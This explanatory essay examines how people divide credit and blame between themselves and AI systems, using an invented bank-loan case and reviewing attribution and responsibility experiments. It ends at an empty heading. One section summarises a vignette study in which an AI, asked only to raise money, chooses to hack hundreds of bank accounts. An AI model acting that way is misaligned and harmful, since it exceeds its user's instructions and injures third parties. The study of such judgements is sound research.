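# Credit and blame in decisions made with AI, and what records can settle

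## What is in dispute when a person and an AI decide together

In many decisions now, an AI system recommends, drafts or carries out a course of action, and a person accepts, changes or supervises the result. When the decision turns out well or badly, somebody has to work out how much each party had to do with it. Psychologists call this kind of judgement an attribution, and they studied how people make attributions about themselves long before AI. Lawyers and philosophers have worked on the related problem of what makes someone responsible. When AI is involved, a computer can store what the system received, what it produced and who approved it, so people can check some of the claims they later make about the decision.

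In an invented case, the owner of a bakery in a seaside town asks a bank for $40,000 to replace an oven. An AI system, which the bank bought from an outside developer, recommends rejecting the application, with a risk score of 81 out of 100 and a one-line reason, "irregular income". The loan officer spends four minutes on the file and rejects the application. A year later, a reviewer finds that the application was sound. The bakery earns most of its money between May and September, as its accounts show, and the system had scored the quiet winters as a sign of trouble.

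The officer tells the reviewer that the system turned the baker down and that nothing on her screen gave her a reason to disagree. The bank's head of lending says that the system only advises and that officers decide. The developer's account manager says that the manual warns against using the score for seasonal businesses, and that the bank chose to have the screen show "reject" for scores above 70. All of this could be true at once. The officer is talking about what produced the rejection, the head of lending about who had the authority, and the account manager about who should have known better.

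In the usual terms, the officer is the user, the bank is the deployer, and the reviewer, who took no part in the decision, is an onlooker.

### Four questions inside one

"Who was responsible?" can mean who caused the rejection, who had control over it, who had a duty to get it right, or who deserves blame. Cause and control are largely questions of fact that a good enough record could answer. Duty is partly a matter of fact, and blame always requires a standard of conduct as well as facts. These distinctions come from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts his scheme to AI systems and treats control as one of the conditions for moral responsibility. Control should be a separate question, because people can often establish who had it before they agree about anything moral.

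On causation, Porter and colleagues require only that a party was *a* cause, not the only or most important one. They suggest a test from legal theory called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The test is to list conditions that were together enough to produce the rejection, such as the score of 81, the cut-off of 70 and the officer's willingness to go along with the screen, and then remove them one at a time. A condition was a cause if the others would not have been enough without it. All of these conditions pass, so the developer, the bank and the officer were each a cause of the rejection.

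Under the simpler counterfactual test, a party caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different had that party acted differently. This test can give the wrong answer when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose the bank also had a rule against lending to any business under three years old, and the bakery was two. The bank would still have refused because of the rule without the score, or because of the score without the rule, so neither is a cause under the counterfactual test. Both are causes under the NESS test, since each belongs to a set of conditions that was enough by itself to produce the refusal. The NESS test does not measure how much each cause contributed, so dividing a result into shares takes further mathematics.

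An event log, meaning a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, actions and approvals, would show the score, the cut-off and the officer's click. It could not show what she would have done if the score had been 40, because that never happened. Someone would have to infer it from how she handled other files.

Control means having had the knowledge, time, means and authority to change the outcome. It is a matter of fact whether the officer could open the accounts from her screen, whether the software let her override the recommendation, and whether she chose to spend four minutes or had sixty files to clear by five o'clock. Most of these facts leave traces. But the conditions that Porter and colleagues propose depend on whether a person could "practically" have chosen otherwise and could "reasonably" have foreseen the consequences, and applying either word requires a standard. So a log can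 establish that she took four minutes, but not whether that was enough, which depends on a judgement about how long a loan file needs.

A person's duties are first set out in documents such as a contract, a bank policy or a statute. Whether a duty was fair to assign is a separate question, for which Porter and colleagues offer four criteria. The duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An instruction to check every recommendation independently may be clear, but it is not achievable if the officer has sixty files a day. Duties can also be overlooked when several organisations are involved. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical AI, lists duties that are unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. The developer's warning about seasonal businesses would be poorly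 communicated if it was in a manual that the purchasing department had but no loan officer ever saw.

Porter and colleagues argue that a person deserves blame only if they were a cause, could have done otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of a standard of care that others could expect. No single condition is sufficient, so a reviewer who has shown that the officer caused the rejection has not yet shown that she did anything wrong. In practice, people easily move from showing cause to assigning blame. NHS England, which runs England's health service, has advised its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated as long as investigators keep the conditions separate. They seem right, since investigators who cannot talk about causes will have trouble preventing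 the next failure.

Porter and colleagues say that an AI system cannot itself be to blame, because it cannot choose not to act as it does, and they describe this as the dominant view among philosophers. It is a philosophical position, so no record could confirm it. Ordinary judgement does not follow it closely. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), which studied AI-assisted bail decisions, participants assigned tasks and obligations more to humans, but assigned cause, blame and liability to humans and AI to a similar degree.

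Legal liability has its own rules. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* notes that such vicarious responsibility can fall on someone who made no causal contribution. If the bank compensates the baker, we can infer little from the payment about who made the mistake.

### How the work is divided

The answers also depend on the arrangement between person and system. In the bakery case the AI only advises, and nothing happens until the officer acts. The relevant measure is her reliance, or how far her final decisions follow the advice. A single agreement is little evidence of reliance, because the log looks much the same whether she studied the accounts and agreed or never opened them. In medicine, where a similar problem arises, Porter and colleagues describe the clinician as a last safeguard after a long chain of design and deployment decisions, who may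 bear all the liability after following a wrong recommendation. One study they cite even advises hospitals to use only tools that present information without making recommendations until product liability law changes.

The bank could instead let the AI act after approval. The system writes the rejection letter, prepares an entry for the baker's credit file, and waits for the officer to press "approve". She authorises an action that she did not compose, so her responsibility depends heavily on what the approval screen showed. If it displayed the letter but not the credit entry, she had formal authority over both but knew only about the letter. If one click approved forty letters, she may not have decided anything about the baker.

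In another arrangement, the AI acts alone within set permissions. The bank might let the system reject any application under $50,000 that scores above 70, with no officer involved. The human decisions then come earlier: somebody set the limit, somebody judged the testing adequate, and somebody decided how often to look at the results. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* works through an example of this type, in which an imaginary crewless ship collides with a crewed vessel while in autonomous mode. Under this arrangement, people on standby can have a duty to step in without the control that would make that duty fair. Porter and colleagues point to drivers who accept, when they switch on a self-driving mode, that they will take over immediately when required, though they often have too little time to do so effectively.

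Real workplaces mix these arrangements, and an arrangement's label may not match what happens. "The system only advises" is a weaker defence if officers departed from its advice in only two of the last thousand files. The head of lending might prefer not to check, but the bank could find that number in its own logs.

### Self-serving attribution

Everyone who describes the bakery case has a stake in the description. Self-serving attribution means taking more credit for good outcomes, or less blame for bad ones, than one's actual part supports. An officer does both when she credits her own judgement for a thriving borrower and blames the score for the baker's rejection.

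*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) provides the main estimate of the bias's size. It pools 266 studies, with 503 independent effects, of how much more readily people trace good events than bad ones to something lasting and general in themselves. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for a good event is higher than roughly 83 per cent of the ratings for bad events. The bias appeared in nearly all samples, but it averaged 1.05 in US samples, 0.70 in other Western ones, 0.30 in Asian ones and 0.21 among people with depression. It was largest in children and older adults. A bank with offices in several countries therefore can't assume that every account it collects will be equally slanted.

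That figure measures an asymmetry, which is not always an error. A skilled officer whose rare failures really do come from bad data would show the same pattern and be right. Calling an attribution self-serving in the strict sense requires knowing what part the person actually played, and most studies of the bias have no measure of that.

In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), participants had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. During some stretches the feedback depended on how close to the centre they hit, and during others it was random, and nobody told them when it switched. After each hit they said whether the result came from skill or chance. The 51 people in the main analysis chose skill significantly more often after success than after failure. When the feedback did depend on skill, they judged its source less accurately after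 failures than after successes, so at least some of the asymmetry is error.

People who deflect blame for failure do not always claim credit for success. In an experiment from *Immune to Situation*, 22 people read sentences about events between themselves and someone else and filled a gap with one of the two names. For bad events, they chose their own name less often than the other person's, by 30 percentage points when they were the actor in the sentence and 15 when they were on the receiving end. For good events, they also chose their own name less often, but the gaps were about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The study is small, but it gives a reason to measure credit and blame separately, particularly in experiments with AI, where the system's advice is another outside cause people can point to, as on the rating scale in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI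 reliance*.

One explanation for the self-serving bias is that it protects self-esteem. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) reviews the evidence, including a study in which people explained their test results in a more self-serving way when they believed the test was well validated than when they believed it was new and unproven. On this explanation, people try harder to explain away a result when it matters more to their self-worth.

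The other explanation does not assume that people are protecting their self-image when they assign credit or blame. People mostly expect their own ability and effort to bring success, so when they succeed, they see nothing to explain. When they fail, they look for whatever was different this time, and they are unlikely to suspect their ability, since it was their reason for expecting success. The loan officer, who knows herself to be careful, looks over the file, finds an odd score, and honestly concludes that the machine was at fault. Shepperd and colleagues cite evidence for this explanation from comparisons of men and women. Early studies found men more self-serving than women on tasks such as darts, at which men expected to do well. When researchers chose tasks on which women expected to excel and men expected to do poorly, the difference reversed.

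The mole experiment compares two explanations close to these. Okamoto and colleagues fitted a model with two possible sources of bias: an inflated idea of one's own accuracy, and a tendency to treat good and bad feedback differently. Participants behaved as though the central target zone were almost twice its real size. Removing that inflation from the model worsened its fit by about 62 points on the standard index, while making the two feedback settings even-handed, one at a time, worsened it by 19 and 38. Someone who thinks the target is that big will sincerely see many misses as bad luck. The experiment doesn't explain why people overrate their aim, and self-esteem may be part of the reason. Shepperd and colleagues regard motive and reasoning as working together. People ask whether they *can* believe a welcome conclusion but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one, and they require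 far more proof for the second.

### What people believe and what they say

The officer might also tell the reviewer something she does not believe, because her job may depend on what she says. People's public accounts can be more or less flattering to themselves than their private beliefs, since boasting can also hurt them. Shepperd and colleagues describe an experiment in which people claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought the claim would stay private than when they thought the group would see it.

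*Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception* describes the question of whether the bias is entirely a performance for other people as still open. The evidence suggests that performance is at most part of it. In *The self-serving attributional bias*, Greenberg, Pyszczynski and Solomon had people do well or badly on a test that mattered to them and found the self-serving pattern among those who answered in private.

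Rewarding accuracy with money or grades is a stricter check, because it gives people a reason to report what they really think. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, assigned 98 business students to be plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27-page file and, before negotiating, guessed what a judge had awarded. A close guess earned them money or points towards their grade, yet the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 above the defendants'. Predicting an award is not quite the same as dividing blame, but each side had evidently come to believe its case was stronger than the file supported. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found a similar effect at international debating competitions, where organisers assign the sides at random. Debaters came to believe factual claims that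 favoured their side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove it.

When someone collects accounts of the bakery case, promising the officer that she can speak freely may stop her from concealing things, but it will do little to correct a mistaken belief she holds sincerely. Warning her about the bias probably will not help either. In earlier work by Babcock and colleagues, people who were told about it expected it in their opponent but thought themselves immune. Asking each side to list the weaknesses in its own case before guessing did help. The gap fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of pairs who failed to settle dropped from 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

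## How people who work with an AI divide credit and blame

Experiments on people who work with an AI seem to contradict each other, partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare people's judgements after good and bad outcomes, which is where self-serving attribution usually shows, and find that participants blame the AI for failures and keep the credit for successes. Others compare people who had an AI partner with people who had a human one, and find that participants accept more responsibility for a failure when the partner is an AI. The loan officer could blame the score for the bakery's rejection more than she credits it for her successful loans, and still accept more blame than she would have if a colleague had recommended the rejection.

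### Students who consulted ChatGPT

In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Shaowei Ren compared how students explained their right and wrong answers. In the study, 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university worked through 24 multiple-choice tasks in logic, reading data and judging whether a claim was credible. Each student first chose an answer alone. A third of them then gave a final answer, and another third consulted ChatGPT first. The rest consulted ChatGPT and then answered three short reflection questions about their own reason for the answer, which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence, and what would make them reject its recommendation. ChatGPT's recommendation was wrong on a third of the tasks. After learning whether they had been right, students rated from 1 to 7 how much their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty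 of the task had each contributed to the result.

Ren averages ability and effort into an internal rating, and AI advice and difficulty into an external one. The attribution index is then:

Index = ½ × [(internal − external, after right answers) + (external − internal, after wrong answers)]

Suppose a student rates the causes of her right answers as 5 for ability, 5 for effort, 5 for the AI's advice and 3 for difficulty. Her internal rating is 5 and her external rating is 4, so the first bracket is 1. For wrong answers, she gives 4 to ability, 4 to effort, 5 to the AI's advice and 4 to difficulty. Her internal rating is now 4 and her external rating is 4.5, so the second bracket is 0.5. Her index is half of 1.5, or 0.75. She gave the AI the same rating both times, so a positive index does not necessarily mean that someone blamed the AI. The index also ignores any preference that stays constant.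 A student who always rated her own ability and effort two points above everything else would score zero, because she would take the blame as readily as the credit.

On an index that runs from −6 to +6, students who used ChatGPT without the reflection questions averaged 0.42, and those who answered the questions averaged 0.21. Both averages are small, but the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. An index of 0.42 means that the internal rating minus the external rating was 0.84 points higher after right answers than after wrong ones.

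Because the index combines four ratings, Ren also analysed them separately. After wrong answers, students without the reflection questions rated the AI's advice 0.46 points higher as a cause than students with them, while the two groups differed less in their ratings of task difficulty. By the formula, the difference in the AI advice rating accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.21 gap between the groups. So a little over half of the effect of the reflection questions seems to come from how much students blamed the AI for their mistakes.

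The index cannot be used to compare these students with those who worked alone, because one of its four ratings is about advice that the second group never received. The experiment therefore does not show whether ChatGPT made anyone more self-serving.

### When blaming the AI is accurate

As with the older studies of the self-serving bias, the 0.42 shows a bias only if it differs from an independent estimate of what the students and the AI each contributed. Ren's figures allow a rough estimate. In the group without reflection questions, ChatGPT was wrong on 33.7 per cent of tasks and students went along with 62.4 per cent of its wrong recommendations, so about 21 per cent of their answers were wrong and matched wrong advice. Students in this group got 27.6 per cent of their answers wrong, so roughly 76 per cent of their mistakes matched ChatGPT's. The same calculation gives about 53 per cent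 for the group with reflection questions.

The questions made students reject more bad advice, so students without them had more reason to blame the AI, and they did blame it more. Ren interprets the difference between the groups as a reduction in self-serving attribution. That may be right, but the students' ratings may instead have accurately reflected what happened in each group.

The credit half of the index has the same problem. Students who worked alone got 65.8 per cent of the answers right, and those who had ChatGPT without the questions got 72.4 per cent, so on average most of the second group's correct answers would probably have been right without ChatGPT. A student in that group could score above zero on the index by accurately reporting that she usually knew the answer and that her mistakes mostly came with bad advice.

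This benchmark is imperfect because agreement with wrong advice does not prove that the advice caused the mistake. A student may have picked the same wrong option before opening ChatGPT. Ren recorded the first answers, which could show whether a student was already wrong without the AI. A student who dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one has a much better case for blaming the AI than one who was wrong from the start, but the paper does not sort the attribution ratings this way. Ren also reports that final answers in the group without reflection questions matched ChatGPT's on 59 per cent of tasks, while the figures for accuracy and for acceptance of wrong advice imply at least 80 per cent. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the 76 and 53 per cent are best treated as estimates.

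Even an exact measure of how much the student and the AI each contributed to a wrong answer would not determine who was to blame, because the instructions reminded students that the final answer should reflect their own judgement. A student who copied the AI's wrong answer did not follow that instruction.

### An AI partner compared with a human one

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second employee. In both versions, something then went wrong. In two of the studies, customers complained of discriminatory lending, and an audit held the team responsible without establishing which member had done what. Participants divided the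 responsibility between the two members by moving a slider from 0 to 100.

In the fourth study, half of the participants imagined that they were on the team themselves, and half read about an employee called Jo. The average share of responsibility given to the human was:

| Jo's or the participant's teammate | Participant's own share | Jo's share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another employee | 45.30 | 55.08 | 9.78 |
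| An AI system | 55.64 | 64.10 | 8.46 |

The second column shows that people took about 10 points more responsibility when teamed with an AI than with a person. With either teammate, they gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than others gave Jo. The table suggests that the effect of the AI partner and this self-serving bias add together, because the gap between self and Jo hardly changed when the teammate was an AI, and the small change could easily be chance. Nyilasy and colleagues instead say that the effect of the AI partner was strong enough to overcome the bias. The story gave the same facts about "you" as about Jo, so the gap cannot come from different information about the case, though a participant might sincerely believe that she would never discriminate.

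The first study found a smaller difference in the same direction, with averages of 47.81 with an AI and 40.81 with a colleague. The AI figure is still under 50, so people put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the AI. Their answers also varied widely. The standard deviation was 24 points with a colleague and 33 with an AI, which is more than random settings of the slider would produce. Many participants must have put nearly everything on the AI and many others nearly everything on themselves, a split that the average does not show.

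The slider may have contributed to the result. It made participants divide responsibility between two parties, so they could not say that both were fully responsible, or hold the bank or the developer responsible. The later studies averaged answers on three sliders. In the second study, participants used these to rate who the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. People may move the punishment slider towards the human only because they cannot imagine punishing software. In the first study, participants rated only who was more responsible, and the effect was the smallest, but that study differed from the others in more than its wording.

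Other features limit how far the studies apply to real disputes. The cases were imaginary, and because all ended badly, they provide no information about credit. The researchers did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance (preregistration). Nobody in the story did anything identifiable, so there is no benchmark for the right answer. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as correct, but a participant who assumes that a bank employee can normally overrule the software has a reason to go above 50.

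Managers seem to react similarly. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes an experiment by the university's researchers Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński on ethically questionable marketing decisions. Managers who took recommendations directly from an AI felt more responsible than those who took them from a human team that used AI tools, and were less willing to go ahead. Managers can easily assign some of the responsibility to a human team, so the result may be due as much to the absence of colleagues as to the presence of an AI.

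Two other papers suggest that people tend to blame the AI. Bocian and Dong (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people assigned moral responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. This comparison between judgements of oneself and of others shows the self-serving pattern fairly clearly. Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, asked 321 participants to judge decisions that a person and an AI had made together, varying the outcome and the point of view. Overall, participants gave more of the responsibility to the AI.

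The finding by Brailsford and colleagues is compatible with the first loan study, in which people also gave the AI slightly more than half but accepted a larger share than people with a human colleague did. It is harder to reconcile with the fourth, in which the human's share exceeded 50. The outcome may affect whether people divide responsibility at all. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that people tend to share responsibility for good outcomes and to look for a single culprit for bad ones, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI. If so, the average rating after a failure could be near the middle even though few individuals thought responsibility was evenly shared.

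### Experiments in which people did something

Most studies that compare an AI with a human partner ask people to imagine a case, but since well before current AI, researchers have also had people carry out tasks with a machine. In *Are Computers Scapegoats* (1998), Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass tested whether people would blame a computer less if its apparent personality resembled theirs. According to the summary in Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), participants who felt unlike the computer blamed it for failure and took credit for success, while those who felt similar to it did the reverse. Moon reported in 2003 that people who had first told a computer something private about themselves gave it more of the credit when a purchase it had helped with went well, and less of the blame when the purchase went badly. The machines in these studies were far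 simpler than ChatGPT, but the results show that how people credit or blame a computer depends on how they feel about it as well as on what it did.

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 students on an outdoor treasure hunt with a phone app, which the researchers had encouraged them to regard as an intelligent teammate. Afterward, the students were told that they had ranked either first or sixty-eighth out of 74 players. These rankings were fake and randomly assigned, so winners and losers had on average played equally well. If winners claim a larger part in the result than losers do, their actual play can't justify the difference.

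Winning or losing had no statistically significant effect on how large a role students assigned to themselves (p = .06) or to the app (p = .15). With 31 people, though, only a very large effect would have shown up, and the result for students' own role was close to significant. Less sociable students claimed a larger role after winning than after losing, which fits self-serving attribution, but they also attributed less intention to the app after losing, which does not fit blaming it. Among more sociable students the pattern was weaker or reversed. Students rated whether they "had control over the game process" and whether the app "deliberately acted in the given way", but somebody could blame an app for a bad route without thinking that it acted deliberately.

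In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave participants a quiz and then feedback that combined their own performance with a teammate's, so a poor result could be the fault of either. According to a University of Portsmouth press release (2024), participants gave more weight to good feedback than to bad when judging both their own ability and their partner's. They came to overestimate both, and were then reluctant to change partners even when a new one might have been better. This is a form of self-serving bias that doesn't involve blaming the partner. People who want to keep believing they are on a good team can do so by overrating their teammate.

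The bias disappeared in a follow-up in which, according to the press release, participants had a "virtual robot" as a partner. One of the researchers concludes that overconfidence is less of a problem for employees who work with a robot or an AI tool. The paper's summary calls the teammate's replacement a "random fundamental", so the robot was apparently a number drawn at random. Unlike a random number, an AI system can be good or bad at a task, and users form opinions about how good it is, so they can overrate or underrate it as they can a colleague. In another experiment, Coutts and colleagues found that people distorted their beliefs more when outcomes came from human actions. An AI's recommendation probably falls somewhere between a human action and a random number, and the experiment doesn't show which it is closer to.

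### What seems to decide the direction

Comparing these studies suggests four conditions that affect whether users shift responsibility to the AI or accept it themselves, although no single experiment has varied everything that differs between the studies.

Participants in some of these studies had little at stake. Those in the loan studies could accept responsibility for discrimination without consequences, since no discrimination had occurred. Ren's students made real mistakes, but their course credit did not depend on their answers. Li, Cui and Hsieh (2024), in *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?*, designed an experiment with a simulated self-driving car partly because few studies had looked at actual users doing real tasks.

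Kirchkamp and Strobel used real money to test whether people feel and act differently when they share a decision with a computer rather than with another person. Two decision-makers could each receive €12 and leave a third person with €2, or all three could receive €10. The unequal split went through only if both decision-makers chose it. In one version, both were people. In another, a computer chose on behalf of one of them, picking the unequal split as often as people had in an earlier session, and that person only received the payment. Earlier research gave some reason to expect people to be more selfish when they share a decision. In one experiment that Kirchkamp and Strobel cite, 26 per cent of people chose the selfish option when deciding alone and 65 per cent when a second person also had to agree. Replacing the human partner with a computer made no detectable difference to how responsible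 or guilty people felt, and little difference to what they chose.

That result counts somewhat against the idea that an AI partner always makes people feel more responsible. However, participants gave their ratings before learning the outcome, so they had no failure to explain. The computer also gave them no advice to accept or reject. An officer who may lose her bonus over the bakery is in a different position, and the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues suggests that having a side to defend would bias her account in her own favour.

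The second condition is how much freedom people think the AI had. Nyilasy and colleagues measured this in their second study, in which participants judged other people's cases. On a scale where 50 meant equal freedom, participants put the human at about 53 when the teammate was another employee and at about 70 when it was an AI. Each additional point of freedom went with 0.30 points more responsibility for the human. At that rate, the 17.6-point difference in freedom would account for 5.3 of the 12.15 points of responsibility that the AI teammate added, a little under half, and the rest has some other source. The same people also gave both ratings a few moments apart, so someone who had just held the human responsible may have rated the human as freer in order to be consistent. A better test would vary how much freedom the AI had and check whether responsibility changed with it. If the explanation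 is right, a system that rejects small loans by itself should attract more of the responsibility than one that advises a loan officer.

The user's own freedom probably matters in the same way. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, an experiment without AI, 40 people rated their responsibility for good and bad outcomes. When they had a choice, they claimed more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones. When the experimenters forced the choice, the gap was about a third as large and could have been due to chance. People who had no say in a decision have less reason to take pride in a good outcome or explain away a bad one. The loan officer's explanations should therefore depend less on how the loan turned out when the bank's software dictates more of the result.

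Ambiguity about who did what is the third condition, and it can shift credit and blame in either direction. Ren's students learned whether their answer was right and could see ChatGPT's recommendation, so when they followed it and failed, they knew the advice was wrong. Participants in the loan studies didn't have this information and had to fall back on general ideas about how banks work, including the idea that employees answer for the tools they use. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers, but this is a guess until somebody runs the same task with and without information about which party made the mistake.

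When the cause is unclear, people also rely on what they already believe about themselves and the AI. Suppose the loan officer thinks that she misjudges one file in ten and that the score is wrong on three in ten, independently of her errors, and suppose that a decision goes wrong whenever either of them is wrong. She would then expect 37 per cent of decisions to go wrong. Among those, the score would be at fault in 81 per cent and she in 27 per cent, with some overlap. Given her beliefs, she would be correct to blame the score three times as often as herself, even if she had no wish to protect her self-esteem. If she actually misjudges three files in ten, her reasoning is still valid, but it leads her to take too little of the blame.

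Alonso, Martinez-Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguous Attribution*, make this argument about voters. Where one party runs the regional government and another the central government, voters tend to credit the party they like for good public services and blame the one they dislike for bad ones. Alonso and colleagues show that this pattern can come from rational updating when voters cannot tell which government was responsible. The pattern disappears where the same party runs both. When the researchers told people the official quality of healthcare, without settling who was responsible for it, people's opinions of the parties moved further in the partisan direction. Telling the officer and the developer that the bakery was a sound borrower could likewise push them further apart, since each would take it as more evidence against the other.

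The last condition is who is watching. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* found about the same gap between good and bad outcomes when people decided alone as when they decided in pairs or groups, so the presence of others does not by itself seem to increase the bias. But people in a group are not necessarily judging each other. Participants in the loan studies answered online to researchers who had no power over them, a less threatening audience than a manager, an insurer or a court. In that setting, accepting responsibility can even be a way of looking good. Nyilasy and colleagues used a short questionnaire in their first study to measure people's tendency to present themselves favourably, and found that this tendency did not account for the result.

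A human colleague can also contradict a false account. If the officer had rejected the bakery on a colleague's advice and then misreported that advice, she would have to expect the colleague to correct her account to the reviewer. With an AI partner, people can discover a false account only by reading a stored record. Ren kept every transcript of the students' conversations with ChatGPT, but did not test whether students divided the blame differently when they knew someone would check the transcripts.

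## How onlookers divide credit and blame

A reviewer is the first to read the loan officer's explanation of the bakery's rejection, and a manager, a regulator, a jury or a newspaper may see it later. People who report a failure usually know roughly who will read their account, and they have reason to give an explanation those readers will accept. Whether writing "the system turned the baker down" helps the officer therefore depends on how onlookers judge a person and an AI that acted together.

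### Who chose the harmful step

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a fictional bank hack. In the story, investigators have confirmed that a widely used AI system broke into hundreds of accounts after a user, Henry Brown, asked it to "generate money quickly". The AI chose hacking by itself. Fifty participants rated the blame each party deserved on separate scales from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 78.4 and Brown 45. Participants also considered the AI more of a cause than Brown and better able to foresee the harm.

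The next experiment varied how much Brown had decided. In one version he told the AI to get the money by infiltrating the bank, so the AI only carried out his plan. In another he merely mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI chose both the goal and the means. A further experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The average blame ratings were:

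| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person orders the hacking, AI does it | 47 | 87 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, person does it | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

The order reversed when Brown chose the means, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the AI's autonomy, because that version also calls Brown "a malicious user" and has him order a crime. Those details would raise his blame whatever people thought about the AI. The swapped roles are a better test. An AI that hacked on a person's orders got 47, while a person who hacked on an AI's orders got 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI is less free to refuse, and so hold whoever gave the order more responsible.

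When the AI had chosen the means, onlookers blamed it about as much whether Brown had set the goal or the AI had set its own. They seem to care more about who chose the harmful step than about how independent the AI was in general.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, reached a related conclusion from cases where a person and a machine each acted independently. In studies with 628 participants, covering driving, medicine and military decisions, people put more blame on whichever party had violated a norm, and this effect did not differ between machines and humans. In one study, more blame for one party also went with less blame for the other. The bank-hack ratings only partly agree, because a person who chose hacking unprompted got 94 and an AI that did the same got 74, so people made some allowance for the AI in that story.

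Onlookers' judgments also depend on who else is in the story. Carro and Lagnado ran a version that included the AI's developer, which had either skipped its safety tests or ignored the results. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause, and their ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI hardly changed. Another version described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, the user's blame fell from about 50 to 28 under this description, although his actions were the same. Participants used separate scales, so they could have blamed the components without blaming him less. A report's author could apparently reduce the user's blame just by describing the AI in more detail.

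### Good outcomes and bad ones

A bank hack has no good outcome, so it can't show how people assign credit. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people read about a driver who either crashed or avoided a crash, in a car whose AI warning assistant was either working or inactive. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the assistant 47 points higher and the driver 28 points lower if the assistant had been working than if it had been inactive. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated a working assistant 137 points higher than an inactive one, and the driver 43 points lower. They rated a working assistant 86 points more responsible for a good outcome than for a bad one.

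Louis Longin told PsyPost (2023) that people may relax their standards when nobody gets hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame it. A simpler possible explanation is that the assistant's job was to warn, and whether the warning prevented the crash depended on the driver. If the driver crashed despite a warning, the assistant had not obviously failed. The bank's system did fail, because its recommendation was wrong, so this experiment gives little reason to expect readers to excuse it. The researchers also ran the crash and no-crash versions in separate stages, without randomly assigning people to them.

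Another 194 people read the crash story with a warning device that did not use AI. They gave the device no extra responsibility when it was working, and Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool. That conclusion holds for the device but is less certain for the driver, whose responsibility rating still fell by 17 points when the device was working. This drop could be due to chance according to the researchers' main statistical model, but a simple comparison gives a range of 6 to 29 points. Some of the reduction in the driver's responsibility seen with the AI may therefore occur with any working device.

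In another experiment, using an AI reduced people's credit without reducing their blame. For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about a blogger called Robin. Robin either writes a post without AI, generates it with a standard chatbot, or generates it with a model trained further on Robin's earlier writing. In every version, Robin skims the post and publishes it, and it turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated only Robin, on a scale from 0 to 100.

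For the useful post, Robin got about 25 points less credit with the standard chatbot than with no AI in the United States, 19 points less in the United Kingdom and 12 points less in China. (A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore.) With the personalised model, Robin got about as much credit as with no AI. For the harmful post, neither model detectably reduced Robin's blame in any of the three countries. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." In the United Kingdom, using either model increased Robin's blame by 11 to 13 points.

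Robin's quick skim probably explains why using AI did not reduce the blame. Failing to check the post was Robin's own lapse, whoever wrote the text. A reader may judge a loan officer who spent four minutes on the bakery's file similarly. However, Earp and colleagues collected their answers in mid-2023, and people may have become more or less forgiving of AI users since.

### Following advice and ignoring it

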